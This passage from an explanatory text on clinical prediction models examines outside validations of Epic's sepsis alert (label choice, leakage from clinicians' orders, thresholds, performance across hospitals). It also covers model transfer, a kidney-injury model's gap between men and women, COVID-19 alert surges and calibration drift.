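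There is some reason to think that removing age from the liver score would help. Being older raises a patient's predicted gain over five years but presumably lowers the gain over a lifetime, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving out an input when the signs differ in this way. Their theorem covers a single model, though, and the liver score is the difference between the predictions of two. Narayanan and colleagues are wary of removing age because taking sensitive inputs out of a model is usually ineffective. They list it as one of three options, alongside collecting better data and adjusting the algorithm so that the ages of the people who receive livers match what society considers fair. A score without age would still count only five years of survival, and other inputs that vary with age, such as a history of diabetes, could reproduce part of age's effect. It would also ignore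 that a 30-year-old with a new liver usually has more years ahead than a 65-year-old. To count those years, the service would have to predict survival over a longer period, and it has now run the scheme long enough to have more of the data that its developers lacked.

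## Independent tests of a widely used sepsis alert

Researchers who tested the Epic sepsis model had less information than those who audited the cost algorithm, who had its label and a better measure of need for the same patients. Epic has not named the three health care organizations that supplied the model's training data, so outside researchers had to rely on the model's scores for patients in their own hospitals and those patients' later outcomes.

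In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that American adults have about 1.7 million hospital stays for sepsis each year, and cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Treatment usually starts with antibiotics and fluids. Recognizing who needs them is hard because early sepsis can look like a milder infection and no single test can confirm it or rule it out. An alert that identified these patients a few hours before the staff did could save many lives. The case for rapid treatment is weaker when sepsis is only a possibility. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), which covers 34,087 patients, reports that the timing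 of antibiotics made little difference to outcomes in that group.

### The label and inputs of version 1

Epic Systems makes the record software that many hospitals run on. Its chief executive put its reach at 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Version 1 of the company's sepsis model is a penalized logistic regression. It uses the risk formula given earlier, but the fitting procedure minimizes

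prediction error + λ × size of the weights,

where λ is a number that the developers choose. The second term makes large weights costly, so an input keeps a large weight only if it reduces the error by enough to justify it. This makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns.

The inputs include age and other demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including antibiotics. Their weights were the same at every hospital. The score runs from 0 to 100, and in most hospitals the software recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

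To train such a model, developers have to decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify the patients, and counted sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the best-known test of the model, objected to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable guide to who was ill. And a model trained this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it, although alerts are most needed for the patients whom clinicians miss.

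Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) found an early sign of a problem with the alert's timing in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, which tested version 1 on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One of the researchers worked for Epic, and they too used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already had, and 44% of the patients who reached a score of 5 had sepsis. But the score reached 5 a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Some of that delay arose because the hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments, and a typical patient had been in the hospital for seven hours before the first score appeared.

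### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) made the model notorious. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the records either met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or contained a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another. By this definition, 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis.

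The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert threshold at 6, the published counts give the following table.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

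More than half of the difference between the PPV of 12% and the 44% in Colorado comes from how common sepsis was. In Colorado, 18% of stays involved sepsis, according to billing codes. If the alert had kept its Colorado sensitivity and specificity in a population where 6.6% have sepsis, its PPV would have been about 20%. The remaining fall, from 20% to 12%, comes from the drop in sensitivity from 66% to 33%.

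Wong, Otles and colleagues also asked how many cases the alert would have added to those doctors were already finding. Of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, doctors had treated 660 promptly, but the other 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would therefore have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

### Epic's reply

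In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the findings and called the Michigan configuration hypothetical. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to screen broadly, while attending physicians and nurses would want a higher threshold that produces fewer false alarms. It also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) adds that predictive models need tuning to each hospital, and that customers have a tool for checking the sepsis model on their own patients and can read how the company developed it.

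The argument about thresholds is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Michigan's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have lowered sensitivity, which was already only 33%. Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, found that higher thresholds reduced false alarms, but the model then missed too many cases and detected the rest even later.

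The argument about the 183 patients is stronger. Sepsis is deadly enough that some hospitals might accept 38 quick checks to reach one undertreated patient, if the alert came early enough to help.

Singh attributed the dispute with Epic to disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, not to errors in Epic's calculations. If a test counts sepsis only when a clinician acted on it and the hospital billed for it, an alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as a false alarm.

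### Predictions made before the doctor acts

A model can look accurate because its score responds to what doctors do. Suppose that ten of 100 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order antibiotics for eight of those ten and for nine of the other 90. A rule that checks only for an antibiotic order has an AUROC of 0.85. Before the orders are placed, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. Although the order is in the record when the score rises, using it is a form of leakage because the doctor who placed it already knows about it.

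*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in version 1, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The study counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that staff already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

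They then evaluated the same model three times on the same hospital's patients. Each time, they took the patient's highest score up to a different cutoff time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

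The first row includes scores from patients who were already septic and often already on treatment, so those scores are useless as warnings. The second row uses the usual method for testing a sepsis model, and its result is close to the 0.63 from 2021. In the third row, the model does no better than chance. Flagging patients at random would also have given a PPV of about 5%, because about 5% of patients had sepsis.

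The size of the drop depended on which order was used as the cutoff. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when only predictions made before the first blood culture order were counted, regardless of other orders. Doctors use blood cultures to look for bacteria in the blood, often because they strongly suspect sepsis. With the first order for fluids as the cutoff, the AUROC was 0.61. Fluids are a weaker test because staff ordered them in only 29% of sepsis cases, typically a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria.

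Part of the decline occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information, not because the model copies doctors. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by the amount of data available and found that the model did worse before the orders in every group, although the gap narrowed as the data increased. They also built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

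As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the 0.15 drop would have happened to a model that used no orders, and the remaining 0.06 is the part most plausibly due to leakage. This assumes the comparison model is a fair one, but nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's worry, which would make the leakage look smaller than it is. Kamran and colleagues suspect the antibiotic inputs in particular, but could not remove them from Epic's model and retest it.

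### One score for the stay or every score

All the Michigan figures are based on one score per hospitalization, the highest eligible one. This is a reasonable way to test whether the alert would ever have gone off in time for a given patient. But a patient scored every 15 minutes for two days has 192 scores, and staff receive the alerts one at a time.

A patient's highest score also depends on how long the patient is observed. If every score had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one false alert would be 21% over six hours, or 24 scores, and 85% over two days. The effect is smaller in practice because a patient's condition changes slowly, so real scores are not independent. It is still large enough that *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar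 observation periods for patients with and without sepsis whenever analysts use the highest score.

This may explain why the model scored below 0.5 in the strictest Michigan test. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and most had a relevant order before then. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and their scores counted until discharge if nobody placed one of the four orders, so they had far more chances to reach a high maximum score. The 0.47 therefore probably understates how well the model could perform early on. The same bias affected the comparison model, so the difference between the two models is more reliable than either number alone.

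The same method can overstate a model's performance in other groups of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, including emergency visits. Patients without sepsis typically left after 4.7 hours, so most had little time to set off a false alert. For patients with sepsis, the study used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alerts. Scored this way, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%.

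Tuttle and colleagues then scored individual predictions on the same stays. At every hour after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over the hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, up from six in the previous analysis. Hospitals often let staff mute an alert, so an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. When the researchers simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

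The time window matters for alerts, too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston, where the model produced alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, for a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital encounter raises the number to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4%, but this includes many cases in which sepsis had begun before the alert. The researchers reported a median warning time of zero minutes.

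### Version 2 under three definitions of sepsis

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. It also changes the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data.

Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained copy of the alert at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and ran it silently on 198,494 more in 2024, so the alerts could not affect treatment. They compared the same scores against three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to hospital records.

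Sepsis-3, common in research, requires suspected infection and a rise in an organ-dysfunction score. SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's hospital quality reporting, uses signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment, which excludes many patients who were suspected of having an infection but turned out not to have one.

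| Definition | Share of encounters | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity, so the AUPRC is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome. This is why the definition with the highest AUPRC is not the one with the highest AUROC. Sepsis-3 cases are more than twice as common as SEP-1 cases, so an alert is more likely to be right under Sepsis-3 even though the model ranks patients less well. The AUPRC is about 13 times the chance level for SEP-1, eight times for Sepsis-3 and six times for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as the AUROC.

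A hospital that looked only at the AUROC could expect too much of the model. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity across all encounters, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. The PPV was 11%, and no threshold raised it above 50%.

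Like Kamran and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues also tested the model using only scores from before clinicians' orders. They concluded that version 2 did not perform significantly worse under any of the three sepsis definitions. That conclusion is too generous for Sepsis-3. Under that definition, they already set sepsis onset at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so excluding scores after the order for one of these could hardly change the result. When they excluded scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose to 0.38, most likely because the restriction left a group of encounters in which sepsis was more common.

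The SEP-1 result is better evidence that version 2 depends less on doctors' suspicions. SEP-1 times the onset of sepsis from inflammation and organ dysfunction, regardless of what staff have ordered, and excluding predictions made after cultures or antibiotics lowered the AUROC only slightly. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, likewise found only a small drop when they counted only predictions made before clinicians' orders.

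Sepsis-3 improves on billing codes, but it still depends on doctors' actions. A computer infers suspected infection from a blood culture order paired with antibiotics (*Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, 2025), so a patient whose infection nobody suspected doesn't qualify. Patients can also meet the definition too late for it to guide treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. They may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description for a study than on a busy ward. But if their answers are even roughly right, a warning of 3.4 hours would often arrive after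 treatment should have begun.

### Label, timing or population

Version 1 ranked patients reasonably well at new hospitals under some scoring methods, which suggests that unfamiliar patients weren't its main problem. Judged on billing codes, it scored 0.73 in Colorado and 0.83 in a later test that Dutta and colleagues cite, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it scored 0.87 when Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction. Timing can explain the fall from there to 0.62 and then 0.47, but distribution shift can't, because the hospital, the weights and the definition of sepsis were all held fixed.

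The model's performance may have carried over to Michigan partly because doctors everywhere order much the same things when they suspect sepsis. If so, the model would perform well late in the stay and poorly early on, which is the pattern Kamran and colleagues found.

Distribution shift probably also reduced the model's accuracy. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 1 in four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition in all of them, and the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some of that spread may reflect how many easy-to-classify emergency visits each health system included. The Houston researchers suspect that their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those in Epic's training data. Neither result shows how much accuracy the model lost outside the hospitals where Epic trained it.

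The effect of the billing codes is harder to judge. The 0.87 suggests that the codes identified roughly the right patients and that Epic's choice of onset time did more harm than its choice of codes. But the Michigan definition relies partly on diagnosis codes and partly on surveillance criteria that involve cultures and antibiotics. It would also have missed many cases that no clinician recognized, so it can't show how badly a model trained on recognized cases performs on unrecognized ones.

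Version 1 looks mainly like a specification failure. Epic trained it to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, using inputs that recorded that recognition, but hospitals wanted to know about sepsis before anyone had recognized it. The evidence is weaker than for the cost algorithm because nobody has published a version of the model with only the label or only the inputs changed. For version 2, Epic changed the label and the type of model and added local training all at once, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes.

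### What past records cannot settle

An alert can still be useful after the first order, so excluding all later predictions is often too harsh. A doctor may order a lactate test out of mild concern and leave antibiotics for later, and an alert in between could speed up treatment. Kamran and colleagues' results allow a less strict test that excludes only predictions made after an order for antibiotics or fluids. On that test, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.55, still close to chance. It is less clear whether version 2's alerts could have sped up treatment, and this can't be determined from hospital records because they don't show what a doctor would have done after seeing an alert.

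As on the invented ward, good care also distorts the count of false alarms, because a justified alert counts as false if early treatment keeps the patient from meeting the sepsis criteria. Another problem is that doctors in Houston saw the alerts throughout the study, and some may have ordered cultures and antibiotics because of them. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition and can also raise the model's score.

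The strongest evidence for the alert is the 183 patients in the 2021 study whose scores crossed the threshold and who received antibiotics late. Their records can't show whether staff who had to evaluate eight patients to find each case of sepsis would have acted on the alert, or whether those patients would have done better if they had.

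## The same model in different hospitals and different years

A model may do badly at one hospital because of a flaw in the model or because of something particular to that hospital. Comparing several hospitals that run the same model helps to separate these explanations. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared the performance of Epic's sepsis alert at nine US hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, before version 2 of the alert came out.

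The alert did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. If so, the alert will tend to be less accurate at hospitals that have more need of it. The study covered nine hospitals, which is too few to show which of the three features matters most, because hospitals that treat many cancer patients probably also have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

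AUROC can fall in this way even if the model gets no worse at scoring any kind of patient. Suppose the patients without sepsis are either easy or hard to tell apart from those with it. The model scores a patient with sepsis above an easy patient, such as a young person with a broken wrist, 98% of the time, but above a hard one, such as someone with a fever after chemotherapy, only 65% of the time. If one in ten of a hospital's patients without sepsis is hard, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.95. At a cancer center where half of them are hard, it is about 0.82. Retraining on the cancer center's patients will help little unless the inputs contain information that distinguishes chemotherapy fevers from sepsis.

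The mix of patients also varies within a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine departments of one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a significant association in all nine departments. Significance depends partly on the number of patients in each department, so the percentages exaggerate or understate the contrast by an unknown amount. Simple scoring rules lost accuracy in departments where their variables were no longer informative, while the accuracy of the machine learning models varied less.

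### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic alert in live use at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each health system first retrained the model on its own past patients. The data start when each system switched the new model on and cover 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. To compare the four systems, the researchers found the score threshold at each that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

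| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

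The two systems with the lower AUROCs are both large academic centers with complicated patients, in line with what Lyons and colleagues found for version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that starts outside the hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay, which is harder to predict. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, which made prediction easier there.

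The order of the hospitals is different for PPV. The model ranks patients best at MetroHealth, but sepsis is so rare there that four in five alerts are false. With the same sensitivity and specificity at Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of the alerts would be true. Michigan's PPV would rise from 13% to about 19% at Oregon's sepsis rate. The difference in sepsis rates therefore explains nearly half of the PPV gap between Michigan and Oregon, and the model's poorer ranking at Michigan explains the rest.

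The thresholds are the most practical finding in the table, because a hospital installing the model might reasonably ask a neighbor what score it uses. If Michigan copied Emory's 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps very few, because it needs a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60%. To illustrate roughly, if the highest scores of Michigan's septic patients were spread evenly from 0 to 35, 60% would reach 14, 17% would reach Oregon's 29, and none would reach 37. Real scores probably have a longer tail. The nurses would notice only that there were few alerts, not that cases were being missed. If Emory copied Michigan's 14 instead, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

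The same score means very different things at different hospitals, partly because local retraining changes the formula, so a 30 at one hospital no longer comes from the same calculation as a 30 at another. The patients also differ, and so do the timing and frequency of their blood tests. Each hospital therefore has to determine the model's threshold on its own patients before turning the alert on.

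The 60% sensitivity leaves out some early sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back, because those scores are too erratic. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and excluded every patient who met the sepsis criteria in that first hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. If the removed cases count as missed, the alert's sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory, 51% in Oregon, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan.

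The exclusion is reasonable in a test of early prediction, because no alert could have given much warning to someone who was septic within an hour of arrival. But a hospital manager who hears "60% of sepsis cases" will probably take it to mean all of them, and nearly a third of sepsis cases at Michigan had no usable score.

### What the new label and the local training achieved

Because version 1 kept running silently at all four systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues could score both versions on the same patients. Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so version 2 did nearly as well at its worst site as version 1 did at its best. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of 7% to 14%, or six to 13 false alarms for each true one, compared with three to seven for version 2. Version 2 still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics,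 lactate or a culture. When it was right, it typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

Version 2 had two advantages in the comparison. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition that the researchers used to judge it, but trained version 1 on billing codes. Staff also saw alerts only from version 2, and, as in Houston, these may have prompted some of the orders that count toward Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so the second effect is probably small. The improvement is too large and too consistent for either effect to explain all of it.

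It is unclear how much of the difference between the two versions came from the new label and how much from local training. All four systems retrained the model, so nobody has tested version 2 as Epic ships it. The spread between the best and worst sites was 0.19 for version 1, which used the same weights everywhere, and 0.10 for version 2. Local training may have removed some of the variation. The rest can't be due mainly to unfamiliar patients, because each copy had trained on patients from its own system. It is more likely due to harder cases at Michigan and Oregon.

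Even with the improved model, staff who respond to every score above the threshold must deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but those that remained were no more accurate.

The most systematic comparison with Epic's own claims is a 2026 meta-analysis from Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. It pooled 22 outside tests of five Epic models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The pooled AUROC was 0.79 for predicting deterioration, 0.76 for death, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.65 for sepsis and 0.62 for missed appointments. All were lower than Epic's figures, and those for sepsis, readmission and death were below the range of uncertainty Epic had given.

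Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model includes local training and did well in the four-system test. This is accurate for sepsis, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1, compared with 95 on version 2, according to Epic's count as reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues. Epic's reply also did not explain why the company's figures for the first generation were too high. The pooled 0.65 predicts little about any particular hospital, because the sepsis studies differ in their patients, definitions and scoring methods.

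### A transfer that held and one that failed

Some sepsis models perform as well at other hospitals as they did where they were built. Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, from its own patient records of 2014 and 2015, and has used it since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.882 in the original test at Duke and 0.943 on Duke patients from a later period.

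In the BerlinICU study, Do and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, a public database of American intensive care patients, and applied it without retraining to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis set off an alarm about every four hours in the American data and more often than every two hours in Berlin.

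The two tests differ in too many ways to show that Duke built the more robust model. One difference is the patients, since most people who visit an emergency department are nowhere near septic, while everyone in intensive care is already gravely ill. Do and colleagues make the same point about other high AUROCs in the literature.

The labels differ too. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint of the Ohio study by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, defines sepsis as at least two signs of inflammation, a sign of organ damage, and an order for a blood culture, all occurring together. The first two come from vital signs and laboratory results, which are also the model's inputs. So the model largely predicts whether its own inputs will soon cross fixed limits, a task that should be much the same in Ohio as in North Carolina. The researchers also used one definition throughout.

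The Berlin hospital's dataset, by contrast, had no record of cultures, so Do and colleagues inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. In the American database, only 74% of the septic patients had antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter of the sepsis cases the model learned from would not have counted as sepsis in Berlin. Part of the fall in performance may come from this difference in how sepsis was defined.

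Another part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted patients without sepsis. The main analysis included every hour up to discharge, and the last hours are easy to classify because the patient is well enough to leave. When Do and colleagues followed each of these patients only for as long as a matched patient with sepsis, the American AUROC dropped by 0.06 and Berlin's barely changed, which narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had seen falls of 0.07 and 0.09 at two other European sites and 0.10 in a second American dataset, so moving the model from America to Europe was not the main problem.

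There is also good evidence that the network had learned patterns specific to the place where it was trained. Do and colleagues tested whether it could predict sepsis as much as 100 hours ahead, which no model should do well. In Berlin its performance dropped toward chance, as expected, but on the American data it stayed well above chance. Something in the American records other than approaching sepsis was distinguishing the patients who would develop it. One possible source is the inputs marking which measurements were missing, since these reveal when doctors ordered a test (image models can pick up comparable cues from a scanner). In Berlin, a plain logistic regression matched or outperformed the network at some time horizons, although the network had done better at every horizon on the American data.

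Local retraining might have recovered some of the loss. Valan and colleagues describe a study by Moor and colleagues in which the models' AUROC was 0.84 where they were trained and 0.76 elsewhere. Retraining on a small sample of local patients helped, but the models still did better where they were first trained.

### A kidney model trained mostly on men

In 2019 DeepMind published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained it on the records of 703,782 US veterans, 94% of whom were men. The model reached an AUROC of 0.92, better than any earlier model. Cao (2024) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, that it caught 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women. The veterans' health system never put the model into use.

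DeepMind didn't release the model, so Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan used 160 decision trees to build an approximation of a simpler version. They trained it on veterans' hospital stays, then tested it on other veterans and on patients at Michigan, who are more evenly split between men and women. It did worse for women than for men in both groups.

The model may have performed worse for women because it was trained on too few of them. Six percent of 703,782 is about 42,000 people, more than many clinical models have in total, but a fitting procedure that minimizes total error gives little weight to errors in such a small share of the data. If that were the only cause, adding women to the training data should fix the problem. Cao and colleagues set aside a fifth of Michigan's 165,359 hospitalizations and used them to train ten more trees, which improved overall accuracy at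 Michigan and narrowed the gap between men and women.

The researchers then tested the extended model on the veterans again, and the gap there grew. In University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao expresses some surprise. The researchers next selected women at Michigan whose recorded characteristics resembled those of the women veterans, but the model still performed differently in the two groups. So neither the number of women nor their age and illnesses could fully account for the result.

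Cao suspects that the veterans' hospitals treat men and women differently in ways that affect the data. If doctors there ordered fewer creatinine tests for women, for example, the model would have less data on them, and the label, which comes from creatinine, would miss more cases. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the finding that the ten new trees, trained on women's records at Michigan, were useless or harmful at the veterans' hospitals.

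In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a kidney-injury model at six health systems. They traced its loss of accuracy to risk factors that differ between populations, which is concept shift, a change in P(Y | X). Some models lose little accuracy on outside patients. Cao lists one for kidney injury after heart surgery whose AUROC fell only from 0.876 to 0.860. This may be because heart surgery patients are a narrow group whom hospitals monitor in similar ways.

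### The arrival of COVID-19

Conditions can also change within a hospital that keeps using the same model. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. To check the nurses' complaint, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that version 1 of the model would produce at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

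| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Some of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had canceled planned operations, which left fewer fairly healthy people in their beds. But even if all 3,525 missing patients had been people without alerts, the share would have risen only to 14.4%, not the actual 20.5%. The other six percentage points, about 410 alerts a day, must come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, or ill in a different way.

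*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by the chair of the Michigan committee that made the decision, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients on the wards have a fever and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 200 feverish patients arrive with COVID-19, of whom ten also have bacterial sepsis. The risk of bacterial sepsis among feverish patients has dropped from 30% to 13%, but the model still gives fever its old weight.

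This is the most cited example of distribution shift in a working hospital, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts without measuring how many were correct. Viruses can cause sepsis, and more than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been correct under a definition based on infection and organ failure. They were still of little use to nurses whose instructions for a sepsis alert assumed a bacterial infection. If so, the pandemic exposed a gap between label and target that had hardly mattered while most sepsis on the wards was bacterial.

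The shutdown was temporary. Wong, Currey and colleagues mention that all four of their health systems, including Michigan, were using version 1 for live alerts until they replaced it with version 2, which Michigan did in late 2024. Sepsis Watch kept its accuracy in Ohio through two years of the pandemic, although Valan and colleagues did not break the results down by wave.

### Slow drift

Most change is less dramatic. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models, each by a different method, from admissions to veterans' hospitals in 2003. They then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients equally well, with AUROCs of around 0.75, but all seven increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury.

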